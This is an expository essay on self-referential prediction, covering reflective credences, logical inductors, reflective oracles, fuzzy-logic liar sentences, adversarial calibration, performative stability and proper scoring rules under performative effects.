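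A belief state is a complete assignment of credences. The coherent belief states that give every axiom credence 1 form a compact, convex set, even though the set has one dimension for every sentence in the language. For a belief state c′, let F(c′) be the set of these states that describe c′ correctly, meaning that they assign 1 to every true statement of the form "the credence in φ is strictly between a and b". F(c′) is nonempty because we can interpret the language's credence symbol as c′ and be certain of that interpretation. It is convex because an average of two states that describe c′ correctly also describes c′ correctly. A version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions then yields a belief state c that belongs to F(c), and so describes itself correctly.

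The theorem also requires that F have no sudden gaps. Consider a series of belief states whose credences in π are 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. A state that describes any of these correctly is certain that the credence is below 1/2. The credence is exactly 1/2 in the limit, and the reflection principle still permits that certainty. If the principle required certainty that the credence is not below 1/2, it would rule out that certainty at the limit, and F would have the same gap as the response function of π.

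The proof is not constructive. It shows that suitable credences exist but not how to compute them, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he announced the result.

### What Annie must disbelieve about herself

The draft also shows that an agent who satisfies the reflection principle cannot be certain of the general statement that she does. A later, stronger result is that if Annie is coherent and satisfies the principle, she cannot give any positive credence to the claim that she is coherent and satisfies it.

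Let R be that claim, and suppose c(R) is above 0. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "Annie's credence in 'if R, then G' is below 1".

R and G cannot both be true. If G is true, her credence in "if R, then G" is below 1. If R is also true, she is certain that this credence is below 1, so she is certain of G. She is then also certain of the weaker claim "if R, then G", so her credence in it is 1, which contradicts G.

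This reasoning is a proof, so Annie is certain that R rules out G. For her, "if R, then G" amounts to "not R", and her credence in it is 1 − c(R), which is below 1. She does satisfy the reflection principle, so she is certain that this credence is below 1. So she is certain of G. But G rules out R, so c(R) must be 0.

Annie is therefore certain of a falsehood about herself. This also defeats a plan to build stronger agents by giving them a small credence in R and raising it through repeated conditioning. Certainty of coherence alone seems harmless. According to a result announced without proof, an agent can satisfy the reflection principle and be certain that she is coherent, as long as she does not also believe the principle.

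She has a credence of 1 in λ, so she is certain that her credence in λ is less than 1. By the reflection principle, she is also certain that it is greater than every rational number below 1, taken one at a time. If her credences are countably additive, she is then certain of all these claims together. This means she is certain that her credence in λ is less than 1 by an infinitesimal amount, which is impossible for a real number.

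*reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this argument to prove that every coherent, reflective agent gives probability zero to any set of "standard" theories, in which her credences are ordinary real numbers. The post traces the problem to countable additivity, and constructs a measure that is only finitely additive, satisfies a version of the reflection principle, and covers only standard theories. The infinitesimals make it harder to claim that this Annie understands her own credences, though someone who cares mainly about consistency may not mind them.

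### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* replaces the existence proof with an algorithm. It treats a credence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the algorithm sets prices, and a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares at the day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting only outcomes consistent with the proofs so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

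*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the criterion to show that the price of any fixed sentence converges. If a price swung between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could keep buying at 0.4 and selling at 0.6 and make unlimited profit, which the criterion rules out.

The market's counterpart of π is a sentence for each day:

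(πₙ) The price of πₙ on day n is less than 1/2.

*Logical Induction* proves in Theorem 4.11.2 (Paradox Resistance) that the price of πₙ on day n tends to 1/2 as n grows. If the threshold is another rational number p between 0 and 1, the price tends to p. If the price were 0.45 or less on infinitely many days, πₙ would be true on those days, and a trader who bought a share on each of them would gain at least 55 cents per share, without limit in total. If the price were 0.55 or more on infinitely many days, a trader could gain as much by selling shares that turn out worthless. A market that no trader can exploit must therefore eventually keep the price between 0.45 and 0.55, and the same reasoning applies to any narrower band around 1/2.

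Each πₙ is either true or false, because the price on day n is a definite number. Once the theorem prover has computed that number, later prices of πₙ can move to 1 or 0. Annie can't settle π this way, because π is about her credence at whatever time she considers it.

Mahtani's point that no shared credence in a collection of such sentences can match their frequency of truth also doesn't apply to the daily sentences, because the market's prices for them need not be exactly the same. Prices can be very slightly below 1/2 on some days and above it on others, which makes some of the sentences true and others false. If the true ones always outnumbered the false ones by a wide margin, a trader could profit without limit by buying a share every day for about 50 cents.

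### Continuous traders

A trader would beat any market if it bought one share of πₙ whenever the price was below 1/2 and sold one otherwise. At a price of 0.49, it pays 49 cents for a share worth a dollar, and at 0.50, it gets 50 cents for a share worth nothing. It gains at least 50 cents every day, whatever the price, just as a bookmaker can profit from any credence that Annie has in π.

The definition of a trader excludes this one because, as Garrabrant and colleagues explain, a trading strategy has to be a continuous function of the prices. A permitted strategy can buy one share at 0.49 and sell one at 0.51, but in between it has to shift gradually from buying to selling. If the change is linear, the strategy trades nothing at 0.50.

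Brouwer's theorem provides such a price for every sentence traded on a given day. The algorithm combines the traders into a single one, with limits on how much each may lose. The argument uses a correction that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This correction is a continuous function from lists of prices to lists of prices, so it leaves some list unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so neither kind of trade can make money.

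The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to the fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore at most one dollar over all days. Suppose the combined trader is the straight-line trader above. If the price is below 1/2 by a small amount d, it buys 100d shares and gains about 50d dollars. On day 10 it can gain at most 1/1024 of a dollar, so the price must be within about 0.00002 of 1/2.

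The continuity requirement works partly by banning the bookmaker who causes the trouble, since someone who can read the price exactly and reverse their order at 1/2 will still beat the market. But traders may change from buying to selling as steeply as they like without a jump, and none of them can beat the market. The algorithm is also far from practical. *Logical Induction* describes it as wasteful of resources, and the algorithm's guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take.

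### Oracles that answer at random

A program that predicts its own output and then does the opposite is a causal version of the liar. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give programs access to an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that can answer questions about them. Given a program M and a rational number p, the oracle reports whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself call the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every program that is sure to halt with an output of 0 or 1:

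- If the probability is above p, the oracle returns 1.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The vertical line now represents the odds with which the oracle can return 1 when the probability it is asked about equals the threshold. Suppose the contrary program K asks the oracle whether K will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the probability is above 1/2, the oracle always returns 1, so K always outputs 0, which is a contradiction. If it is below 1/2, the oracle always returns 0, so K always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, K must therefore output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which means that the oracle returns 1 half the time. With a threshold of 0.3, the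 oracle must return 1 in 70 percent of calls so that K outputs 1 in the other 30 percent, the same odds as in Yudkowsky's example.

But the odds here are real frequencies. If we run K many times, about half the outputs will be 1, so 1/2 is a calibrated forecast. Annie's credence of 1/2 about π doesn't correspond to any such frequency.

K cannot make the oracle wrong by querying it repeatedly. Suppose K queries it 1,001 times and outputs 1 if fewer than half of the answers are 1. The oracle randomizes independently on each call, so K's probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in q, the probability that a single call returns 1. The polynomial falls steeply near q = 1/2, but it is continuous and equals 1/2 at that point. Fallenstein and colleagues use such polynomials to turn any suitable finite set of questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answer probabilities. A more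 general proof covers all questions at once.

K could contradict the oracle's answer if it could compute q instead of sampling it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses this idea to show that no program can compute a reflective oracle. If a program could, K could use it to compute q to within 1/3, then output 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. K's output would then be certain, so the oracle would have to return the correct answer every time. But K's estimate of q would be accurate enough to identify that answer, and K would output the opposite, which is a contradiction.

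The paper also proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's odds, though it cannot compute how close its current estimates are. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a definition that covers programs that may run forever. The oracle answers as if the probability that such a program never halts were divided in some way between the outputs 0 and 1.

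Scriven's Predictor and Avoider fit into this framework as players of Matching Pennies. Each chooses heads or tails, and Predictor wins if the choices match, while Avoider wins if they differ. If both are deterministic programs that try to simulate each other, they never finish. If they instead query a reflective oracle to find the better choice, they play the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which each chooses heads with probability one half. Each can then know the exact probability that the other will choose heads, so Predictor's forecast is correct, but it gives him no advantage over Avoider.

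### Degrees of truth

The values in a many-valued logic represent degrees of truth rather than an agent's knowledge of the truth. In the logic of the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz, a sentence can have any truth value v from 0 to 1, and its negation has the value 1 − v, so the liar sentence can consistently have the value 1/2. Vezerides and Kehagias (2018), in *The Liar and Related Paradoxes*, credit this solution to the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh.

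They extend it to finite collections of sentences about each other's truth values. A collection of M sentences gives M equations in M unknown values. If the operations for "and", "or" and "not" are continuous, the equations have a solution by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For example, let A be the sentence "B is true" and B the sentence "A is false". The equations for their values are a = b and b = 1 − a, so both sentences have the value 1/2.

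The solution depends on how the logic treats claims about exact truth values. Vezerides and Kehagias give the claim "X has truth value t" the value 1 − |v − t|, where v is the actual value of X. If X has the value 0.9, the claim that X has truth value 1 is therefore 0.9 true rather than false.

Suppose we add an operator for "is fully true" that gives 1 if v = 1 and 0 for any smaller v, and apply it to the sentence "This sentence is not fully true". If the sentence's value is 1, it is fully true, so its value should be 0. If its value is below 1, it is not fully true, so its value should be 1. The sentence therefore has no consistent value. Its response jumps downward as π's does, but at 1 instead of 1/2.

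A continuous approximation of the operator avoids the contradiction. If the value of "is fully true" falls from 1 to 0 along a line of slope k, the sentence has the value k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for k = 1 and 0.99 for k = 99. A commenter on *Infinitesimally False* points out that "This sentence has truth value 0" has no consistent value either. A co-author replies that the logic can handle only continuous operations, and calls this a real compromise, though a smaller one than many other theories of truth require.

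Leaving out the sharp operator is not enough if the language also has arithmetic and can generalize over all whole numbers. *Infinitesimally False* explains a 1994 proof of this by the logician Greg Restall. Łukasiewicz logic has a strong form of "and", under which n copies of a sentence with value v have the joint value 1 − n(1 − v), or 0 if that is negative. If v = 0.99, a hundred copies have the joint value 0. Restall's sentence S is equivalent to "for some n, n copies of S joined by strong 'and' are false". If S has the value 1, every such conjunction has the value 1, so S should have the value 0. If S has any smaller value, a long enough conjunction has the value 0, so S should have the value 1. Each operation is continuous, but combining infinitely many of them creates a sharp test for whether a sentence has the value 1.

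*Infinitesimally False* proposes to avoid the problem by adding truth values that differ from 1 by an infinitesimal and letting "for some n" cover numbers only up to an infinitely large bound N. The truth value of S is then about 1/N below 1, much as Annie was certain that her credence in λ was infinitesimally below 1. But *Infinitesimally False* also questions whether this gives a language its own truth predicate. Because the quantifiers reach only as far as N, the result may instead be a series of theories that can each express truth only for smaller ones.

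## Forecasting when the response jumps

The logics and algorithms above avoid the paradox by keeping an exact test of the threshold out of the theory. A forecaster can't do this when her readers act on a cutoff, because the cutoff is part of their behaviour. Statisticians came across this problem in the 1980s through a question about weather forecasts that didn't at first involve feedback.

### An opponent who reads the forecast

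*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who starts with a prior probability distribution over all possible sequences of wet and dry days. Each day she announces the probability of rain given the weather so far. Dawid proved that if she is coherent, she is certain that she will be calibrated. He also noted that she cannot adjust later forecasts to make up for past miscalibration without becoming incoherent. A prior that was calibrated on every possible sequence would avoid this conflict, but Dawid doubted that one could exist.

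Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, needed only a page to show that none does. Suppose that whenever the forecaster announces x, it rains with probability f(x), where

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x ≤ 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x > 1/2.

No x satisfies f(x) = x. If she announces x repeatedly, the frequency of rain on those days approaches f(x), not x. Real weather doesn't react to forecasts. The function f describes an imaginary opponent, and its only purpose is to produce a sequence on which the prior fails.

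This opponent is fairly mild. A forecaster who always announces 0.501 gets rain on 49.9 percent of days, so she is very nearly calibrated. In a comment in the same issue, Dawid described a harsher opponent, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. This is the response function of π, and every forecast misses by at least 1/2. Learning from experience does not help the forecaster, because the opponent chooses the weather after seeing her forecast. Yet a bystander who can run her method can predict every day's weather with certainty.

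Her certainty that she will be calibrated is misplaced here. The bound on Annie's trust in the lamp explains why she doesn't foresee this. Whatever she announces, she gives the opponent's rule at most an even chance of holding that day. Before the first day, she therefore gives it less than one chance in a million of holding for twenty days in a row, and no chance of holding forever.

### Hiding the draw from the opponent

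Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) lets the forecaster randomize. In the usual version of this game, described in Gupta and Ramdas's *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except her random draws. He may know that she will announce 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, but he has to choose the weather before he learns which. *Asymptotic Calibration* proves that by randomizing, she can bring her forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as she likes, whatever he does.

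A simple method of this kind divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, and the forecaster announces the midpoint of a bin. For each bin, she keeps a record of whether it has rained too often or too rarely on the days she used it:

- The excess A is the number of rainy days minus the number that the bin's upper end would allow.
- The shortfall B is the number of rainy days that the bin's lower end would require minus the actual number.

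If some bin has neither an excess nor a shortfall, she announces that bin. Otherwise every bin has one or the other. The lowest bin cannot have a shortfall and the highest cannot have an excess, so some bin with an excess A lies directly below one with a shortfall B. She announces the lower bin with probability B/(A + B) and the upper one with probability A/(A + B).

Let b be the boundary between the two bins, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Announcing the lower bin adds y − b to A, and announcing the upper bin adds b − y to B. The expected change in A² + B² is therefore at most

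2(y − b) × [AB/(A + B) − AB/(A + B)] + 1.

The bracket is zero, so the weather has no effect on the first term. The sum of the squares over all bins grows by at most 1 per day on average, so after T days it is at most T on average. For m bins, this limits the expected total of all excesses and shortfalls to √(mT), or √(m/T) per day. With ten bins and 100,000 days, the frequencies fall outside their bins by at most 0.01 on average. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the 1/√T rate is the best possible in general.

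The forecaster needs very little randomness. The method above randomizes only between two neighbouring bins, and Kakade and Foster found that a forecaster can compute a single number and round it at random to a nearby value.

However, the bracket vanishes only because y is the same whichever bin she announces. Voters and doctors see the number she announces, not the odds she used to choose it. Suppose the boundary is 1/2 and it rains exactly when she announces the lower bin. Then announcing the lower bin adds 1/2 to A, announcing the upper one adds 1/2 to B, and both totals grow without limit. So Foster and Vohra's result does not help a public forecaster when her readers' response to the drawn number jumps.

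### Tests that change gradually with the forecast

In 2005 Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed a method called defensive forecasting, which uses no randomness and lets the opponent see the forecast first. Instead, it limits how people may check the forecasts. A test is a function c(p) that gives a weight to each error, and the forecaster passes it if the total

E = the sum of c(p)(y − p) over all days so far

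stays small compared with the number of days. The test c(p) = 1 checks whether the forecasts are right on average. The test c(p) = p gives high forecasts more weight, so it can detect high forecasts that are too high and low ones that are too low. A test that is 1 at a single value of p and 0 elsewhere checks ordinary calibration at that value.

The forecaster has to pass several tests at once. Perdomo describes a version of the method known as K29. With a finite list of tests, the forecaster takes each possible forecast p, multiplies each test's total E by that test's weight c(p), and adds up the results to get S(p). If S(1) is 0 or more, she announces 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is 0 or less, she announces 0. If neither holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. If the tests are continuous, so is S, and by the intermediate value theorem S(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1. She announces that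 p.

In all three cases S(p)(y − p) is at most 0, whatever y is. With k tests whose weights lie between −1 and 1, the sum of the squared totals grows each day by 2S(p)(y − p) plus at most k. After T days the sum is at most kT, so no total exceeds √(kT). The proof follows the same pattern as the one for bins, except that the choice of p, rather than balanced odds, keeps the product from increasing the sum. The bound therefore holds even though the opponent chose y after seeing p. The algorithm for logical inductors uses a similar argument against its continuous traders.

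When we run K29 against Dawid's opponent with the tests c(p) = 1 and c(p) = p, the first five forecasts are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the next seven are 0.50, 0.22, 0.62, 0.27, 0.62, 0.29 and 0.61. The forecasts keep alternating between a number below 1/2 and one above it, and the gap slowly shrinks to about 0.01 by the ten-thousandth day. It rains after every low forecast and stays dry after every high one, so each forecast is still wrong by about 1/2. K29 passes both tests anyway, because they give nearly equal weight to forecasts just below and just above 1/2, so the errors cancel.

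Published forecasts, like the clinic's scores, have finitely many digits, so a program can read all of them and check whether the forecast has reached 1/2. Continuous tests therefore can't be defended here by citing another principle of Brouwer's, that every computable function of a real number is continuous. That principle applies to a program that receives the endless digits of a real number p one at a time, which may never be able to determine whether p has reached 1/2.

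### Calibration on the outcomes that a predictor causes

Perdomo applies these methods to people who respond to predictions. Each person has features x, such as age and smoking history, and receives a prediction p. The outcome y then comes from a distribution that can depend on x and p in any way, including with jumps. A predictor is performatively multicalibrated for a set C of tests if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C,

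where E stands for the average over the people, predictions and outcomes that result from using the predictor. If the only test is c = 1, the predictions merely have to be right on average, which is the condition that Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani considered. A test that is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else requires the predictions to be right on average for smokers too. Equivalently, no test in the set can distinguish the real outcomes from tosses of coins that land heads with the predicted probabilities.

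Perdomo's theorem starts from any online algorithm that keeps all the totals below some bound Regret(T), where Regret(T)/T tends to zero, against an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. Real people are one such opponent, and usually a less hostile one. The developer runs the algorithm on n people and saves the prediction rule it used for each. The finished predictor then draws one of the n saved rules at random for every new person and applies it. This step is called an online-to-batch conversion. With probability at least 1 − δ, the finished predictor's error on every test is at most

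Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where |C| is the number of tests. The first term bounds the average error during the run. The second allows for luck, since the same people might have had other outcomes. For K29 and a finite set of tests, the first term is √(|C|/n). With ten tests, a million people and δ = 0.05, the whole bound is about 0.012. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and no method can improve on that rate in general, because even estimating the bias of an ordinary coin requires as many observations.

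This does not require the response to be continuous, but Perdomo's corollary for finite sets of tests requires the tests to be continuous in p. The corollary could not hold for all tests, as two discontinuous ones show. The first is 1 for predictions below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for predictions of 1/2 or more and 0 otherwise. If people respond as π does, every prediction below 1/2 is too low by more than 1/2, and every other prediction is too high by at least 1/2. The sizes of the errors on the two tests therefore add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4, however the predictor randomizes. No online algorithm can satisfy the theorem's premise for these two tests.

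One of Perdomo's examples has a much smaller jump. The response is p + 0.01 if p is at most 1/2, and p − 0.01 otherwise, so no single prediction is self-consistent. A predictor that announces 1/2 half the time and a slightly higher number the other half passes every continuous test almost perfectly. The paper's introduction informally extends this to all bounded tests, but the theorem covers only continuous ones. The discontinuous test of whether p is above 1/2 gives an error of 0.005.

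Continuous tests are enough for stability under squared error, however. Let h(x) be the prediction of some rival model. For any y,

(y − h)² − (y − p)² = (p − h)² + 2(y − p)(p − h).

If the predictor passes the tests c = p and c = h(x) to within ε, the last term averages at least −4ε. Because (p − h)² is never negative, the rival can then beat the predictor by at most 4ε on the data the predictor produces.

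### Stable mixtures of models

Perdomo assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not features, which excludes loan applicants who change their records to look safer. Farina and Perdomo drop this assumption and allow other kinds of loss. They consider a mixture of models. Each time someone uses the mixture, one model is drawn, and its predictions affect the data. The mixture's stability gap is how much lower the best single model's average loss would have been than the mixture's on the pooled data from all the draws. Farina and Perdomo call the mixture ε-stable if this gap is at most ε.

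Their main theorem concerns regret, which is the total loss of the models an algorithm used minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. A no-regret algorithm keeps this difference small compared with the number of rounds T, even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing each model. Many such algorithms exist. According to the theorem, if a deterministic no-regret algorithm deploys the models θ₁, …, θ_T, the mixture that gives them equal weight is Regret/T-stable on average over the random data.

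The proof compares each θₜ with one fixed rival model. Let aₜ be the expected amount by which θₜ does worse than the rival on data from D(θₜ), and let bₜ be the amount by which it did worse on the data point that arrived in round t. The earlier data determine θₜ, and the new data point is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so given the past, bₜ has mean aₜ and aₜ − bₜ has mean zero. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, so their sum also has mean zero, however much each round depends on the ones before. The sum of the aₜ therefore has the same mean as the sum of the bₜ, which is at most the regret. Dividing by T gives the mixture's stability gap.

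The proof doesn't assume continuity. It also needs no new method for handling feedback, because no-regret algorithms already work against an opponent who sees the model first. The same argument applies when the data depend on every model deployed so far, and when several companies' models affect each other's data, as with competing navigation apps. To use the resulting mixture, though, the companies would all have to draw the same past round.

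How fast the gap shrinks depends on the loss. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all past data gives a bound proportional to (log T)/T. If the loss is only convex, gradient descent gives a bound proportional to 1/√T. Both methods are computationally easy, whereas finding a single nearly stable model is PPAD-hard in general.

### Fitting to all past data

Farina and Perdomo illustrate the theorem with their 0/1 example, in which the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Each new model is again the average of the past outcomes, and starting from 0 the first six rounds are:

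| Round | Model | Outcome | Average outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 | 1/2 |

From round 3 on, the model is 1/2 in odd rounds and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in even rounds t. Any other starting value at or below 1/2 gives the same models from round 2 on.

After ten rounds the models have a total squared error of 4.44. The best single model for the same ten outcomes is 1/2, with a total of 2.5, so the mixture has a stability gap of 0.19. After a thousand rounds the gap is about 0.003, which is below the theorem's bound of 0.008.

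The low regret comes from using all past data, and mixing alone does not produce it. Plain retraining, which uses only the latest data, alternates between the models 0 and 1. Each has a squared error of 1 on the data it produces, while the constant model 1/2 has an error of 1/4 on the pooled data. An equal mixture of 0 and 1 therefore has a gap of 0.75.

In this example, a mixture can make the gap as small as we like, but never exactly zero. Every model has a squared error of at least 1/4 on its own data, and only the model 1/2 achieves 1/4. A mixture that contains any other model therefore has an average error above 1/4, while the best constant model for a pool of zeros and ones has an error of at most 1/4. If the mixture contains only the model 1/2, all the outcomes are 1 and the model 1 has no error, so the gap is 1/4.

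### Fewer deployments

A thousand rounds of retraining means deploying a thousand models. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) gives a method that needs roughly d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. With Farina and Perdomo's earlier method, the number of deployments grows as a power of 1/ε.

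The method comes from a second proof that nearly stable mixtures exist, which treats the problem as a game. One player chooses a mixture, and the other chooses a rival model and wins the amount by which it outperforms the mixture on the mixture's data. If the rival is chosen first, the player choosing the mixture can copy it, and the other player wins nothing. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the order of choice does not affect what the players can achieve. So there are mixtures against which the other player wins almost nothing, even when choosing the rival afterwards.

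To find one, the developer deploys a model and measures the slope of the loss on the data it produces. The slope shows which side of the deployed model the better-fitting models are on, so she can discard the other side of the parameter space. She then deploys a model from the remaining region and repeats the process until that region is small enough. She can then compute how much weight to give each deployed model without deploying any more.

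With one parameter, this is the same halving that located a fixed point of a continuous response, except that here it closes in on the jump. In the example above, the model 1/2 produces a 1, so better-fitting models lie above it. The model 3/4 produces a 0, so better-fitting models lie below it, and the same happens at 5/8 and 9/16. The tenth model is 1/2 + 1/1024. An equal mixture of it with the first model, which is on the other side of the jump, has a gap of about 0.0005. Fitting to all past data takes about 7,400 rounds to reach a gap that small.

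For small tolerances (ε below about 1/d), Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. But the number of deployments the new method needs grows with d, which is a serious drawback for large models. The guarantee for gradient descent does not depend directly on d. If we scale the problem so that the slope limit times the width of the parameter space is 1, gradient descent is guaranteed to reach a gap of 0.01 after 22,500 deployments, whereas d alone is a million for a model with a million parameters. The new method is better for small models or very strict tolerances.

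When the ratio εβ/γ from the guarantee for plain retraining is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with the average of its models, which is itself nearly stable. This doesn't work for the 0/1 example, because the jump makes the sensitivity ε infinite.

The loss must also be convex. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4, so their method gives no guarantee for neural networks.

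### Errors that cancel only on average

In the 0/1 example, the average model and the average outcome both approach 1/2, and a developer who looks at all the data has almost no reason to switch to any single model. In this sense the mixture solves the problem of endless retraining. But the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is exactly 1/2 and 0 whenever it is above 1/2, which the test "is the forecast above 1/2?" detects. In a long run, half the predictions are above 1/2, and each is too high by about 1/2, so the error on this test is close to 1/4, however small the stability gap is.

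A forecaster can be calibrated even when outcomes alternate. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), rainy and dry days alternate and the forecaster announces 50 percent every day, which is calibrated but not very informative. Outcomes also alternate for the models in the mixture, but their predictions alternate with the outcomes, so anyone who knows the cutoff can tell the outcome from the prediction.

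Rounding the predictions to whole percentages before checking them would hide the problem, since nearly all of them would become 50 percent, and the outcome is 1 in half of those cases. But the developer could not publish the rounded predictions, because people would then respond to exactly 50 percent every time, and every outcome would be 1. The mixture looks calibrated only if whoever checks the predictions reads them less precisely than the people who respond to them.

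At the clinic, where doctors treat everyone with a score of at least 0.3, a stable mixture could give each patient a score of 0.299 or 0.301 with equal odds. Half the patients would get treatment, and the average score and average relapse rate would both be 0.3. But patients with a score of 0.301 would relapse at a rate of 0.2, and those with 0.299 at a rate of 0.4. If doctors instead misread scores at random, every patient can have a score of 0.3, and 30 percent of them do relapse. Both schemes assign treatment at random, but the mixture does so before the clinic announces the score. The score therefore shows who will get treatment, and it still differs by about 0.1 from the relapse rate of the patients who receive it.

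Annie could also use a mixture, drawing her credence in π at random from just below 1/2 and just above it. Over many sentences like π, each with its own draw, about half would be true, and her average credence would be close to 1/2. But the original contradiction still applies to any particular credence if she knows which side of 1/2 it is on. It goes away only if she can't tell, and the reflection principle left her equally unsure of which side she was on.

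## The consistent prediction and the most accurate one

Even when no prediction is self-consistent, some predictions are more accurate than others. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a public-health example. A forecaster announces the probability p of a large Covid outbreak. The authorities impose social distancing if p is above 1/2, and distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. Under squared error, a forecast of 1/2 or less has a loss of (1 − p)², which falls from 1 to 1/4 as p rises to 1/2. A forecast above 1/2 has a loss of p², which is more than 1/4. The best forecast is therefore 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, although an outbreak is certain when the forecaster announces 1/2. In the terms used for trained models, 1/2 is performatively optimal and no forecast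 is performatively stable.

The consistent prediction and the most accurate one can also differ when both exist. In the biased-coin example of Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors, the stable model has θ = 0.267 and correctly predicts a probability of 0.767 for the first group. The optimal model has θ = 0.4 and predicts 0.9 for that group, where the event then happens only 80 percent of the time. Its loss is still lower, at 0.170 against 0.179, because its exaggerated predictions push the groups' event rates further apart, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

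### Learning and steering

For a yes-or-no event, the expected squared error of a prediction p has two parts:

(p − r(p))² + r(p)(1 − r(p)).

The first part is the squared gap between the prediction and the probability it brings about. The second is the variance of the outcome, which remains even if the prediction is right. It is 1/4 for an event as uncertain as a coin toss and 0 for a certain one. At a fixed point the gap is zero, but the variance may still be high. An optimal prediction minimizes the sum of the two parts, so it can include a gap if this lowers the variance by more than the squared gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to the current data, from steering, which moves the data to where the loss is lower.

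If r is smooth and the optimal p is strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

p − r(p) = r′(p) × (p − 1/2).

At the optimum, the gap between the prediction and the resulting probability is the slope of the response times the prediction's distance from 1/2. For the first group in the coin example, this is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. An optimal prediction is self-consistent only if the response is flat at that point or the prediction is exactly 1/2. The underdog voters' forecast of 0.5 was both consistent and optimal because it was exactly 1/2. If their response were 0.8 − 0.4p, the consistent forecast would be 0.571 and the optimal one 0.556.

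### Scoring rules that reward a wrong forecast

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error, a forecaster who has no influence on the event maximizes her expected score only by reporting what she believes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every such rule can fail when forecasts influence events. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast that rules nothing out, there is a response whose only fixed point is that forecast, and whose slope never exceeds a limit below 1, for which some other report scores better. Such failures are also typical. If the scoring rule is smooth and a smooth response is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the probability is zero that any forecast short of certainty is both a fixed point and the best report.

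One of their examples concerns a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers who withdraw their savings if a run looks likely. The response is

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have a loss of 0.09. But the newspaper gets its lowest loss, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946. A newspaper that cared only about its score would overstate the danger and cause the run.

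The distance between the best report and the truth depends on how much influence the forecaster has. With squared error and two outcomes, it is at most half the steepest slope of the response. For predictions over five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear responses and found the best report in 948 cases. On average, the best report was a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point.

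A different scoring rule can shrink the gap. Let G(p) be the expected score of someone who correctly reports p. For a smooth rule and response, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − r(p) = r′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

Here G′ is the gain from pushing the true probability upward, and G″ is how heavily the rule penalizes a small misreport. With squared error, their ratio is p − 1/2, as before. With an exponential rule, where G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so we can make the gap as small as we like by choosing a large enough K. But a large K also makes the stakes extremely uneven. To keep the gap below 0.01 for slopes up to 1, K has to be about 100, and a small misreport near 2/3 is then penalized about 17 million times as heavily as one near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees a small gap has stakes that vary exponentially. With three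 or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for all responses of a given sensitivity.

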